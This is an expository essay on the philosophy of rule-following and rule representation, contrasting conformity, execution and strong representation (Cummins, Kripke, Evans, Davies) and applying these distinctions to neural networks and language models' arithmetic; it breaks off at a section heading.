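# Strong and weak representation of rules in neural networks, and tests for locating them

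## Conforming to a rule, executing it and representing it

A rule is a general statement of what to do, or of what follows, under given conditions, such as "if the light is red, stop" or "to add two numbers, begin with the last digits and carry". Many things behave as some rule describes, but far fewer contain a statement of the rule. Telling the two apart is an old problem in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. It is now also a practical problem for researchers who study artificial neural networks, because the networks learn from examples and nobody programs in the rules that their behaviour appears to follow.

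Ronald de Sousa's *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (1991) places behaviour that fits a rule between two extremes. At one extreme, a stone in free fall gains speed exactly as a law of motion describes. Working out its velocity from the law takes calculus, but nobody supposes that the stone does any. At the other extreme, a cook follows a memorised recipe. The cook can state the recipe, justify it and apply it at will, and for de Sousa anyone who can do this with a rule plainly represents it. A cyclist falls somewhere between. To stay upright, a cyclist has to steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists conform to this rule, but hardly any of them could state it.

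A pocket calculator is another intermediate case. The example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, and Spitzer (2016) works through it in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. When someone keys in 2 + 2, the calculator gives the right answer because engineers who knew arithmetic designed its circuits to do so, not because it uses a stored rule. It represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but not the rules of addition, even though those rules explain why its circuits are laid out as they are.

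A system *conforms* to a rule when it produces the outputs that the rule describes, however it produces them. It *executes* a rule when its internal process follows the steps that the rule specifies, and a rule that a system executes is an *instruction*. It *represents* a rule when one of its states has the rule as its content, as a sentence in a cookbook does. The physical or computational state that carries a content is its *vehicle*. Ink on a page and a pattern of activity in a cook's brain can both be vehicles for the same recipe.

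In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) argued that a system can execute a rule without representing it. He imagined a chess system whose program contains the line "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". While it plays, the system represents where the pieces stand and how far the game has gone, but it builds no representation of the line about the queen. It executes that line, in Cummins's comparison, as a rubber band executes "if pulled then stretch". Although the program's text is stored on a disk inside the machine, Cummins argued that it is there for the interpreter, a separate piece of software that reads the lines and carries them out. If an engineer hardwired the same chess player, the text would be gone and the play would not change. Strong representation requires more than executing an instruction. The structure that explains why the system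 executes the instruction must itself represent it.

The rubber band shows how little a system needs to execute a rule. Executing a one-step rule is almost the same as dependably conforming to it. The two differ when the rule describes a series of steps, since two machines may give the same sums while only one of them carries digits from column to column.

### Same answers, different rules

The best-known argument that behaviour does not determine which rule someone is following comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined a second operation, "quus", that gives the same answer as "plus" for every sum this person has done so far. x quus y is the ordinary sum of x and y if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

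| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person had always meant quus by "+", so the answer that fits past use is 5. No past sum refutes this suggestion, though Kripke granted that it is mad. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the reason, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

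The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the replies to the sceptic that Kripke considered. One reply is that we learnt a general instruction for adding, not a list of sums, but the sceptic can give the instruction a deviant reading too. Another appeals to the answers we are disposed to give. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too large to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Kripke also rejected the reply that each of us is, in effect, a machine whose operations embody addition.

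Kripke was asking whether any fact about a speaker makes it true that she meant plus. Someone studying a trained network can leave that question open and keep the modest part of his argument, which is that any finite set of answers fits many rules. They can also inspect the network's internals, which could distinguish a mechanism with a cut-off at 57 from one without. This would help a good deal in predicting what the network does with 68 and 57, though it would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who wants to know what makes one continuation correct.

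This worry arises in practice. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a mathematical study of how to extend functions on lists, opens with quus and points out that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items can be expected to fail somewhere before 20,000. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found a similar failure when language models add numbers. They trained SmolLM, which has 135 million weights, on sums of numbers with at most six digits. Its accuracy was 94.67% on new sums of that size, 15.85% with seven or eight digits, and zero with nine or ten. The accuracy of a larger model, Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, fell from 98.6% to 13.6% and then to 2.3% as the numbers got longer.

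Barman and colleagues argue that a system with the rule would get worse gradually, not abruptly, as the numbers grew. That seems right, though they concede that longer sums also test whether a model can represent longer numerals at all. When they gave another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about which digits line up, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training rose from zero to 34.2%. Because these models are small, their failures don't show what the largest systems can do.

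Correct answers can also mislead about whether a model executed a rule. In a separate experiment, Barman and colleagues put a step-by-step addition rule in the prompt and asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to show every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps were right in only 24 of those 90.

Quus agrees with plus only up to a point, but a lookup table can match a procedure on every case that anyone tries. One calculator might store all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and look up each answer, while another adds the ones, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Both give the same answers throughout this range. Spitzer counts the table's entries as explicit representations because the machine finds and uses them. The first calculator therefore explicitly represents 10,000 particular sums but no general rule. The second explicitly represents neither the sums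 nor the rule, although only the second executes the procedure.

Damaging the two machines would show the difference between them. Corrupting one entry in the table would make one sum wrong, while cutting the carry from the ones column in the other machine would make 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, each by ten. People seem to use both methods. The teaching note *Do you know how to add?* observes that most adults remember that 3 + 8 is 11 and need a process for anything longer.

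### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. In the standard arrangement that de Sousa describes, the units form an input layer, which receives the data, an output layer, which gives the answer, and *hidden layers* between them. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. For each input the network processes, each unit takes on a number, called its *activation*.

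Suppose a unit receives two inputs, each either 1 or 0 and each with a weight of 0.6, and has a fixed offset of −1, which acts as a threshold. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and the offset, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With both inputs on, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the unit is active. With one input on, the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the unit passes on zero. The unit conforms to the rule "respond only if both inputs are on", but it contains only three numbers and no statement of the rule. Raising the first weight to 1.2 changes the rule, so that the unit responds whenever the first input is on, regardless of the second.

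Training sets the weights, which usually start at random values. The training program shows the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the desired output for two active inputs were 0.5, the unit above would fall short by 0.3. Raising each weight by a tenth of the shortfall, to 0.63, would bring the output to 0.26. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the output error to find the adjustments for weights in the hidden layers. Large networks have billions of weights and repeat this process a great many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. Paul Smolensky, whom de Sousa quotes, wrote, "Knowledge in a connectionist system lies in its connection strengths". "Connectionist" is the older word for such networks.

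Most current language models are *transformers*, networks built to handle sequences. The model cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. At every position in the text, each layer first applies an *attention* step, which computes how relevant each earlier position is to the present one and brings in information from those positions in proportion. A small network of ordinary units then processes the result. Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position, so the vector is a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for each possible next token. Given the text "68 + 57 =", attention has to bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, because that is where the model predicts the start of the answer. The vector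 at that position is still a list of numbers, with no explicit statement of a rule such as "carry the one".

### Local and distributed representation

Such a list might still contain a representation of a rule, but its form makes the rule hard to find. In a *local* representation, one unit stands for one content. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quotes a description of an "ideal" image classifier like this, in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. In a *distributed* representation, many units or weights carry a content together, and each also helps to carry others. Four units can show the difference, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

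| Content | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Round | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Striped | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Large | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

Activity in the second unit means "round" in the local scheme, but in the distributed scheme it may belong to "red" or "round", and the first and third units are needed to tell which. Switching the second unit off removes one content from the local scheme and damages two in the distributed one. The distributed patterns for "red" and "striped" add up to 1 1 1 1, as do those for "round" and "large", so a red striped object and a large round one produce the same activations. The distributed scheme has greater capacity, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, while the local scheme can represent only four contents.

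### What depends on the difference

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, describe two drivers who stop at a red light. One knows the traffic regulations. The other has never heard of them and stops because the colour is pretty. Both conform to the rule, but only the first driver's stopping has an explanation that mentions the rule as something the driver has in mind. (Hahn and Chater also speak of "strong" and "weak" uses of the word "rule". Their weak use makes no claim about how anyone represents the regularity, so it is closer to conformity than to any kind of representation.)

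Whether a system uses a rule or only conforms to it also affects what we should expect it to do next. Hahn and Chater take the English past tense as their example. A speaker might apply the rule "add -ed", with further rules for the exceptions, or might treat each new verb like the known verb it sounds most like, without using rules. Both methods could produce equally good results, but they require different kinds of learning, and they may differ in which verbs are easy and in how well they tolerate errors in the data. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to change a system. De Sousa borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer slows almost to a halt at around 35 users. The programmer can't fix this by raising that number to 60, because the number isn't stored in the machine's memory.

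Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Cummins agreed that such remarks can be useful, but he did not count the executed rule as a belief. On his account, a belief is a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that can be assessed against evidence. His imagined chess system has such representations about the board, but none about its policy for the queen. By the same standard, faultless addition does not by itself show that a network knows a rule of addition.

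A researcher who suspects that a trained network contains a rule can state the rule exactly, look for internal states that track it, and then change those states to see how the network's behaviour changes. Two more demanding tests follow, which are matching the network to a whole procedure and checking whether the system can reason with the rule.

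## Cummins's criterion for representing an instruction

Cummins worked for about ten years on the difference between executing a rule and representing one. He called executing a rule *E-representation*. A system E-represents a program when its structure makes it go through the program's steps. The term appears in his 1977 paper "Programs in the Explanation of Behavior" and in his book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (Cummins, 1983).

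De Sousa quotes a passage in which Cummins treated the program as an observer's description of a chain of causes, not as something further inside the system that directs those steps. To say that a system E-represents a program is only to say that it has the structure in question, so the E-representation can't be what gave it that structure. The system also doesn't consult the program as an "internal manual" as it goes along. Cummins added that a cook can execute a recipe that exists nowhere, in the cook or outside, and that citing the recipe can still explain what the cook does. De Sousa's example is a "soap bubble computer", in which a soap film solves a shortest-path problem by settling into shape, without containing any analysis of that process.

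Neither *Inexplicit Information* nor de Sousa's article calls the representation of an instruction "strong" or "weak", and those words are also missing from the 1983 passage that de Sousa quotes. Hahn and Chater do use them, but for two ways of using the word "rule". On their strong reading, a rule is an internal statement of a regularity, in a particular format, and the statement helps to cause the behaviour. That is close to what Cummins denied of his chess system, and the two labels fit his distinction well. Put as a criterion, it has three conditions. A system strongly represents an instruction I when:

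1. The system can execute I.
2. Some structural features of the system, F, account for that capacity.
3. F is a representation of I.

Weak representation requires only the first two conditions, so it is the same as E-representation. Every system that strongly represents an instruction also weakly represents it.

### What each condition rules out

If Cummins's criterion did not require execution, owning a rulebook would be enough to meet it. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle but has learnt the formula for steering one from a physics text represents the rule, yet cannot use it to stay upright. Cummins thought there was ample evidence that people can know a rule without being able to execute it. De Sousa makes the related point that knowing the bicycle formula in that form does not help a rider.

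The requirement that F account for the capacity excludes representations that have no effect on behavior. Suppose an engineer hardwires Cummins's chess player but leaves the old program text on a disk that nothing reads. The machine executes the rule about the queen and also contains a sentence stating it. But if someone edits the sentence to say "knight", the machine will still bring out its queen, because the wiring alone produces the behavior. The same feature, F, has to both explain the capacity and represent the rule. Researchers can easily overlook this condition when studying neural networks, where a pattern of activations may match a rule perfectly yet have no effect on the output.

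If F need not represent I, then everything that behaves reliably represents a rule. Cummins accepted that even his rubber band represents its rule in a "degenerate" sense, just as masses represent "coalesce with other masses". Used this way, "represents" no longer distinguishes the cook who has memorised a recipe from the falling stone.

Whether neural networks meet even the requirement of execution is in dispute. The philosopher Martin Roth argued in 2005 that connectionist systems can execute programs. On his view, a system must preserve the program's functional structure but need not go through the steps one after another. *Connectionist Computation*, a blog post announcing a conference paper on the subject, holds instead that some of these systems compute without executing any program. If that is true of a given network, the network only conforms to the rule and represents it neither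 strongly nor weakly, however good its answers are.

### Four ways to bring out a queen

A chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" may execute no rule about queens. Cummins used this example to show that many different mechanisms could produce the same behavior, and only some of them involve a rule to get the queen out early.

Cummins began with a simple case. Suppose a chess program has a rule that whenever a certain circumstance arises, the system should form the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The circumstance usually arises early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen. The running system therefore regularly forms the explicit goal "deploy the queen", although nothing in the program mentions queens or openings. Cummins concluded that we should look for representations in the running system, not in the program. The analogous mistake with a neural network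 would be to search the weights for content that exists only in the activations, and only on certain inputs.

To make the case interesting, Cummins then assumed that the system never forms any such goal. That leaves *inexplicit information*, his term for information, true or false, that a system has although no symbol in it carries that content. He described three kinds.

*Control-implicit* information depends on the order in which a program does things. Suppose a system for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if nothing in its memory records this, because it could not otherwise have reached that instruction.

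A chess system could bring out its queen early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, moving on to a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lower one. Its designer might expect this to hold the queen back, but wrote the scoring routine with the middle and end of the game in mind, so it gives a lot of credit for aggression. If an acceptable move needs a score of 6, say, and no opening move by a lesser piece scores more than 5, the search will reach the queen within the first few moves. When it turns to the queen, the system in effect assumes far too early that every other move is too timid.

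*Domain-implicit* information lies partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagined giving someone directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions lead to a particular place, but a reader can't deduce where it is from them, even knowing the starting point. Given a second set of directions, to a friend's house, the reader couldn't tell whether the two men live at the same address without following both routes, on the ground or on a detailed map. Directions that use parked cars as landmarks work when the neighbours park in their usual places, but may lead somewhere else when they don't.

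In the chess version, the opponents take the place of the streets. The system's tactics for gaining control of the centre aren't very good. Strong opponents respond to them in much the same way each time, until only the queen can protect the system's knights, and the system brings it out early. Cummins remarked that if anyone has the goal of early queen deployment here, it is the opponent. He still counted the habit as a flaw in the program, just as bad directions are at fault when they lead to the wrong house.

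The system executes the instruction about the queen itself only in the remaining kind. The information then lies in whatever physical facts enable the system to do this, and an observer can put that information into words.

The criterion gives different results on the rule about the queen for systems that play alike. The system with the instruction weakly represents the rule. The systems with the misjudged search order and the poor tactics don't execute the rule, so they merely conform to it. Experiments could distinguish these systems. The habit is domain-implicit in the system with poor tactics, so it should fade against weak opponents who don't exploit those tactics. Giving less credit for aggression should end the habit in the system with the misjudged search order. Only the system that executes the instruction has a single line whose removal would end the habit without changing anything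 else.

### A rule in memory and a rule in the program

Cummins's second main example, a system called FIXIT, diagnoses faults in household appliances. FIXIT is an *expert system*, a program meant to match a human expert at some task, and such programs consist of *productions*, rules of the form "if C then A". The system has a working memory that holds its current information. When something there matches the condition C, the system performs the action A. One of FIXIT's productions would be:

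(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in.

When the entry "doesn't start" appears in working memory, (R) applies and the system checks the plug. The system must then record the check, and (R) needs a further clause about this record, because otherwise its condition would keep matching forever.

Most people who are not experts, Cummins suggested, have no such rule. They have the goal of getting the appliance to start, and a belief:

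(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, then it won't start.

From these they work out that they should check the plug. The expert skips the reasoning and just checks.

Cummins rejected the usual view in artificial intelligence that (R) and (B) hold the same knowledge in two forms, one procedural and one declarative. He argued that a system with access to (R) knows what to do, whereas a system with (B) has to figure it out, so the second should be slower and make different mistakes. He gave no examples of these mistakes, but a battery-powered radio could produce one. Told that the radio runs on batteries, a system reasoning from (B) will see that (B) doesn't apply and won't try to plug the radio in, while a system with only (R) will look for a cable. (B) also supports an inference in the other direction: if the appliance has started, it must be plugged in. (R) doesn't support this inference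 because it is not a claim about appliances. Cummins seems to be right that the two differ in content and not just in form.

A system that reasons from (B) will nearly always behave as (R) describes, and a representation inside it explains why. But that representation is of a fact about appliances, so the system does not strongly represent (R). To meet the criterion, the representation that drives the behaviour must have the rule itself as its content.

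FIXIT could have (R) itself either as a rule stored in its memory or as an instruction in the program it executes. According to Cummins, the literature on expert systems paid little attention to this distinction, which makes no practical difference to an engineer until the system has to alter its own productions. A system can rewrite a rule only if it has the rule as an item in memory. A neural network's ability to learn is not evidence that it has its rules in this form, because a separate training program changes the weights and the network never processes them as statements.

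### Whose representation it is

When Cummins's chess system runs on an ordinary computer, the text of its program is in the machine, and editing the line about the queen changes the play. Although this looks like strong representation, Cummins answers that the text is there for the interpreter. His answer depends on the assumption that a representation is always a representation *to* some system. The interpreter and the chess system are separate systems, and the chess system can't look anything up in the interpreter's file. It can access its own record of the board, which it creates by executing instructions such as "if opponent has moved then update the current position".

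Four systems show how the criterion works when it takes this into account.

| System | Instruction | What accounts for the capacity to execute it | Is that a representation of the instruction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber band | If pulled, stretch | The elasticity of the rubber | No | Weak |
| Hardwired chess circuit | If it is early in the game, deploy the queen | The wiring | No | Weak |
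| Interpreter with a stored chess program | If it is early in the game, deploy the queen | The program text, together with the interpreter | Yes, to the interpreter but not to the chess system | Strong for the interpreter, weak for the chess system |
| Production system with a rule in its database | If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in | The stored rule, together with the routine that looks it up and acts on it | Yes, to the production system | Strong |

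The last row applies only if the rule is among the system's data. In an ordinary expert system the productions *are* the program, so the result is the same as for the chess system. Cummins concluded from this that a system can be good at diagnosing faults or playing chess without knowing the sorts of things that repairers and chess players typically know.

A critic might reply that the last two rows describe the same arrangement, since the part of FIXIT that looks up (R) and acts on it could be called an interpreter, and (R) a representation to that interpreter, not to FIXIT. Cummins could best answer by pointing to what else each system can do with the rule. FIXIT keeps (R) alongside its information about the appliance, where its other processes can use it, whereas no process of the chess system can use the program file. But this is a difference of degree. If only the look-up routine could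 access FIXIT's database, FIXIT would be hard to distinguish from a computer running a program.

Hahn and Chater raise a similar problem about levels of description. Production systems can carry out any computation, so a programmer could use productions to build the past-tense model that copies the most similar known verb. The model would then be rule-based at the level of the programming, even though it has no rules at the level of verbs. Hahn and Chater conclude that any claim about rules has to specify a level. For the same reason, whether a network represents a rule has no clear answer until we specify which system is supposed to represent it, and at what level.

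### Stored rules and the regress

A stored rule does nothing until control passes to it. Cummins mentioned this in a note and called it trivial from the standpoint of artificial intelligence, since every programmer knows that putting a rule in memory won't get it executed. But if (R) needs a routine to look it up and act on it, then that routine, which is not a representation of (R), accounts for part of FIXIT's capacity to execute (R). Taken strictly, the criterion would then count no stored rule as strongly represented.

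Cummins doesn't take up this objection in the essay, but there is a reasonable reply. We need to explain why the system executes this instruction rather than another. The stored text can explain this, but the look-up routine can't, because it is the same whichever rule is in the database. If an engineer changes the end of (R) to "find out if the fuse has blown", FIXIT will check the fuse, and its other rules will work as before. Damage to the look-up routine would affect all the rules. On this reading, F is the part that determines which instruction the system executes. The reply works well for machines that keep their rules separate from the machinery that applies them, but much less well for other machines.

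A further question is whether the look-up routine must itself follow a represented rule. De Sousa answers it with Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises, *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but declines to conclude *q*. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts both premises must accept *q*. If that is the reason for concluding *q*, it ought to be among the premises, so Achilles adds a third: "if *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*". The Tortoise accepts this too but still does not conclude *q*, because the list does not yet include the claim that these three premises together are enough. Adding a fourth premise would not help, and however long the list grows, the Tortoise must at some point draw the conclusion without a further premise.

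The same thing would happen to FIXIT if it had to read every rule before executing it. To apply (R), it would first have to read a rule such as "when a stored rule's condition matches, perform its action". To apply that rule, it would need another rule about how to apply rules, and so on, so it would never get to the plug. The system must therefore execute some instructions without representing them. De Sousa calls this bottom layer the *functional architecture*, a term he borrows from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It consists of basic operations that work as they do because of the laws of nature, not because anyone programmed them.

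The regress argument is sound, but it shows only that no system represents all of its instructions. It doesn't show how many a system does represent, or which ones. A machine might have a few built-in operations and read all its other instructions from memory, or it might read none. In a neural network, the multiplying and adding at every unit are built in. The argument doesn't settle whether the network also represents a rule about carrying digits.

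The argument does show why Cummins thought unrepresented instructions were so important to explanation. A system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only because the system executes instructions, and a chess system has a representation of the board only because it executes the instruction to update one. He complained that cognitive science had neglected this because it was fixated on "knowledge representation".

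De Sousa agrees that no system could follow rules of any kind without E-representation, but he thinks Cummins's contrast overlooks differences among cases of E-representation. Some have a better claim than others to be genuine representation. The number of users at which a computer slows to a halt has a worse claim than the soap film does, and some other cases might be genuine. He rejects explicitness as the test, because the tortoise example shows that not every rule can be explicit, and proposes a test based on evolution. A process has a function if it exists because processes of its kind have generally had a certain effect, and where natural selection is the reason, he is willing to speak of genuine representation. The cells in the visual system that detect edges meet this standard, but a falling stone does not.

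The proposal fills a gap, because the criterion requires F to be a representation but does not define what makes something one. But de Sousa was concerned mainly with representations of how things are, such as the position of an edge, not with instructions. Evolution may explain why a cell's activity stands for an edge, but it does not follow that anything in the eye stands for the procedure by which the eye finds edges, which strong representation of an instruction would require. His proposal also fits trained networks awkwardly. Training preserves weights because of their effects, much as selection preserves traits, but de Sousa required the history to be "specifically evolutionary".

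### Representing a rule and believing it

Cummins presented availability as a premise and openness to evidence as necessary conditions for belief, but did not say they are sufficient.

If (R) is only an instruction, FIXIT checks the plug when an appliance is dead and does nothing else with (R). If (R) is also available as a premise, FIXIT can put it to other uses. For example, before visiting a house where the refrigerator won't start, it could infer that it will need to reach the socket, and so ask the owner to pull the refrigerator away from the wall. Openness to evidence is a little harder to apply, because an instruction is neither true nor false. But a system could record how often the plug turned out to be the problem, and after 200 visits and two loose plugs, it might start checking something else first. Cummins adds that even his chess system's representations of the board are open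 to evidence only "if CHESS is a learner".

Strong representation and belief can each occur without the other. An ordinary interpreter strongly represents the line about the queen because it reads and executes it, but it draws no further conclusions from the line and doesn't evaluate whether early queen moves win games. The physics student who can't ride has a belief about steering and can reason from it, but can't execute the rule. A network's ability to discuss a rule therefore doesn't establish that the rule guides its behavior, and a network guided by a stored rule may be unable to reason with it. Researchers have to test language models for each separately.

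A common reply to Cummins is that a system that executes a rule thereby has *procedural* knowledge of it, as people know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how. He granted that ordinary speech allows this for cognitive systems. But nobody says that a rubber band knows how to stretch, although it executes its rule in the same way. The chess system differs from the rubber band because its instructions operate on representations of the board, and this may well justify talk of know-how. But those representations are about the positions of the pieces, so they give the system no knowledge of its rule about the queen. Cummins reserved the term "procedural knowledge" for a system that has a rule such as (R) in its memory.

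Oddly, on Cummins's view, a rule "ceases to be knowledge" when practice turns it into an instruction that the expert simply executes. Human experts can often still state the rules they learnt as beginners, so the knowledge may survive alongside the instruction but no longer explain their performance. Cummins was even willing to deny that executed rules amount to tacit knowledge. The philosopher Martin Davies, by contrast, defends a kind of tacit knowledge that requires more than correct behaviour but not a statement of the rule.

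## Other criteria: tacit knowledge, explicitness and rule governance

Davies's account builds on an idea that the philosopher Gareth Evans explained with a tiny invented language in his essay "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, giving 100 sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

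A theory of what these 100 sentences mean could have 100 axioms, one per sentence, beginning with "*Fa* means that John is bald". Or it could have 20 axioms, one per word, plus the combination rule that a sentence is true if the thing its name refers to has the property its predicate stands for. Both theories give the same 100 meanings. Anyone who understands the language conforms to both, so testing her on what the sentences mean can't show which theory, if either, describes how she understands them.

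The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar. Quine asked what could make it true that one set of rules guides a speaker if many sets fit what she says and she can't state any of them. Evans answered that the different sets lead to different predictions about what happens when she learns or loses something.

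| Change in the speaker | 100 sentence axioms | 20 word axioms and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the entry for *Fa*, or for *a* | 1 sentence lost | 10 sentences lost |
| Loses two entries: two sentences, or one name and one predicate | 2 sentences lost | 19 sentences lost |
| Loses the rule of combination | No such rule to lose | 100 sentences lost |
| Learns an eleventh name | Needs 10 new entries | Needs 1 new entry |

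A speaker who loses a name and a predicate loses 19 sentences, not 20, because one sentence contains both. Ten well-chosen sentences include every word once, so a speaker with word entries who has learnt those ten could work out the other 90. A speaker with a list would have to learn each of those 90 separately.

Injuries can mislead, though. If a brain stored all ten of its list entries about John side by side, one injury might destroy them all. Smaller injuries would then show that the entries were separate, because some would remove *Fa* and spare every other sentence about John or baldness.

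### Davies's three conditions

Davies turned Evans's idea into conditions that any system can meet or fail, including a neural network. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets them out as follows:

1. *Semantic description.* The system's input and output states represent something.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Where several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one component of the system accounts for all of them.
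3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that share an element of meaning also share a physical property, and this property determines which component processes them. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

In Evans's language, the inputs are sentences and the outputs are beliefs about what they mean. A speaker has tacit knowledge of the axiom for *a* if a single component is involved whenever she understands one of the ten sentences about John. Davies, quoted by Budding, says this component "operates as a causal common factor", and a speaker with a list has no such component.

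These conditions exclude the rubber band because a pull doesn't represent anything, even though the band's elasticity is a common cause of all its stretching. Cummins's hardwired chess player is a harder case. If its inputs represent board positions and one circuit causes every early queen move, it seems to have tacit knowledge of the rule about the queen. Cummins could accept this description of the circuit and still refuse to call it knowledge. Budding acknowledges that others have had the same doubt, because a speaker may lack the concepts needed to state a rule that she tacitly knows, and may be able to use it only for forming sentences. Budding sets the question aside and treats tacit knowledge as a kind of causal explanation.

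Budding, following Davies, uses "strong" and "weak" differently from Cummins. In this usage, the strong notion of knowledge is explicit representation of a rule, the weak notion is mere conformity to it, and tacit knowledge lies in between. Cummins's weak representation requires more than conformity, so tacit knowledge is closer to it than to Davies's weak notion.

### Can a network have tacit knowledge?

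Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. Smolensky had pointed out that in such a network the pattern of activity for a word changes with its context, so "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, nothing ensures that they engage the same component, and causal systematicity fails too.

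Budding replies that the condition is too strict. On her weaker version, inputs with similar meanings need only produce vectors that lie near one another. Six units are enough to show how this could work for two of Evans's names:

| Sentence | Pattern for the name |
|---|---|
| *Fa* | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| *Ga* | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| *Ha* | 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| *Fb* | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| *Gb* | 0 0 0 1 0 1 |
| *Hb* | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |

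No unit is active in all three patterns for *a*. But any two of these patterns differ in only two places, while every pattern for *a* differs from every pattern for *b* in four. A later unit that becomes active when at least two of the first three units are active would respond to *a* in all three sentences and never to *b*. One component can therefore handle every sentence about John without the patterns all sharing a unit, so Budding seems right that Davies asked for more than his purpose required.

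Nearness alone doesn't produce such a component. The network might instead have three later units, one for each pattern, in which case it would be using a list. Only a test of causal systematicity can settle this. Budding relies here on experiments in which researchers edited one association in a language model and its answers to paraphrases also changed. She calls this evidence preliminary.

A transformer may not need the weaker condition for Evans's language, because a token usually has the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from information about position, until attention brings in the context. The weaker condition matters more when two prompts refer to the same thing in different words.

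The experiments also concern something narrower than a general rule. Budding counts the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris as a semantic rule because it covers many prompts, but in Evans's language it corresponds to a single axiom. Tacit knowledge of the rule of combination would require a component that works for any name and any predicate, including new ones.

Budding also distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge by how much work an observer has to do to find it. An engineer can read a rule off a program's source code but needs special methods to find one in a network. By this measure, better research tools could make a network's knowledge more explicit without changing the network. (She mentions another version, on which knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe its content even in principle.) It seems more promising to ask how much work the system itself has to do.

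### Explicitness as ease of use

In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed judging whether information is explicit by how quickly a system can use it. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh began with four properties of words on a page: they have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, that meaning is definite, and a reader has direct access to it. People tend to assume that explicit mental representations must have the same properties. Kirsh considered access the most important, and wrote that explicitness "has more to do with what is present in a process sense". His standard was that the system can use the information in *constant time*, meaning time that does not grow with the size of the task.

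This makes explicitness depend on the question being asked. A speaker with word axioms can find out who *a* refers to by reading one entry, while a speaker with the list has to compare "*Fa* means that John is bald" with "*Ga* means that John is happy" and notice what they have in common. But the speaker with the list can find out what *Fa* means by reading one entry, while the speaker with word axioms has to combine two.

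The constant-time requirement seems too strict. A long sentence takes longer to read than a short one, so most written English, including the cook's recipe, would not count as explicit. Treating explicitness as a matter of degree would avoid this problem, and *Explicitness with psychological ground* does so while keeping a structural requirement.

The philosopher Andy Clark added that explicitness also depends on how many different ways a system can use the information. A calculator's wiring applies the carrying rule very fast, but only when adding. A student who has learnt the rule can also use it to find a mistake in someone else's sum, so on Clark's view the student's knowledge of the rule is more explicit.

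Steiner objects that this approach describes what the system can do with a representation, not the representation itself. For example, the visual system seems to have physically distinct states that carry information for only one process, and on Clark's second dimension they would be inexplicit just because no other process can use them. The approach also treats information that a system could retrieve the same as information it is retrieving now. Both objections have merit, but the one about vision is weaker against Kirsh's test of speed, since the process that uses those states may read them very quickly.

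Steiner's criterion for explicit representation is not ease of use but a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content at that time. Two such structures may share some of their units but not all. A pattern of activations in a network could therefore represent something explicitly. Weights that store many contents at once may still affect what the network does, but they could not represent those contents explicitly. On this view, a rule that exists only in such weights is not explicit, however quickly the network applies it.

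### Following a rule for the first time

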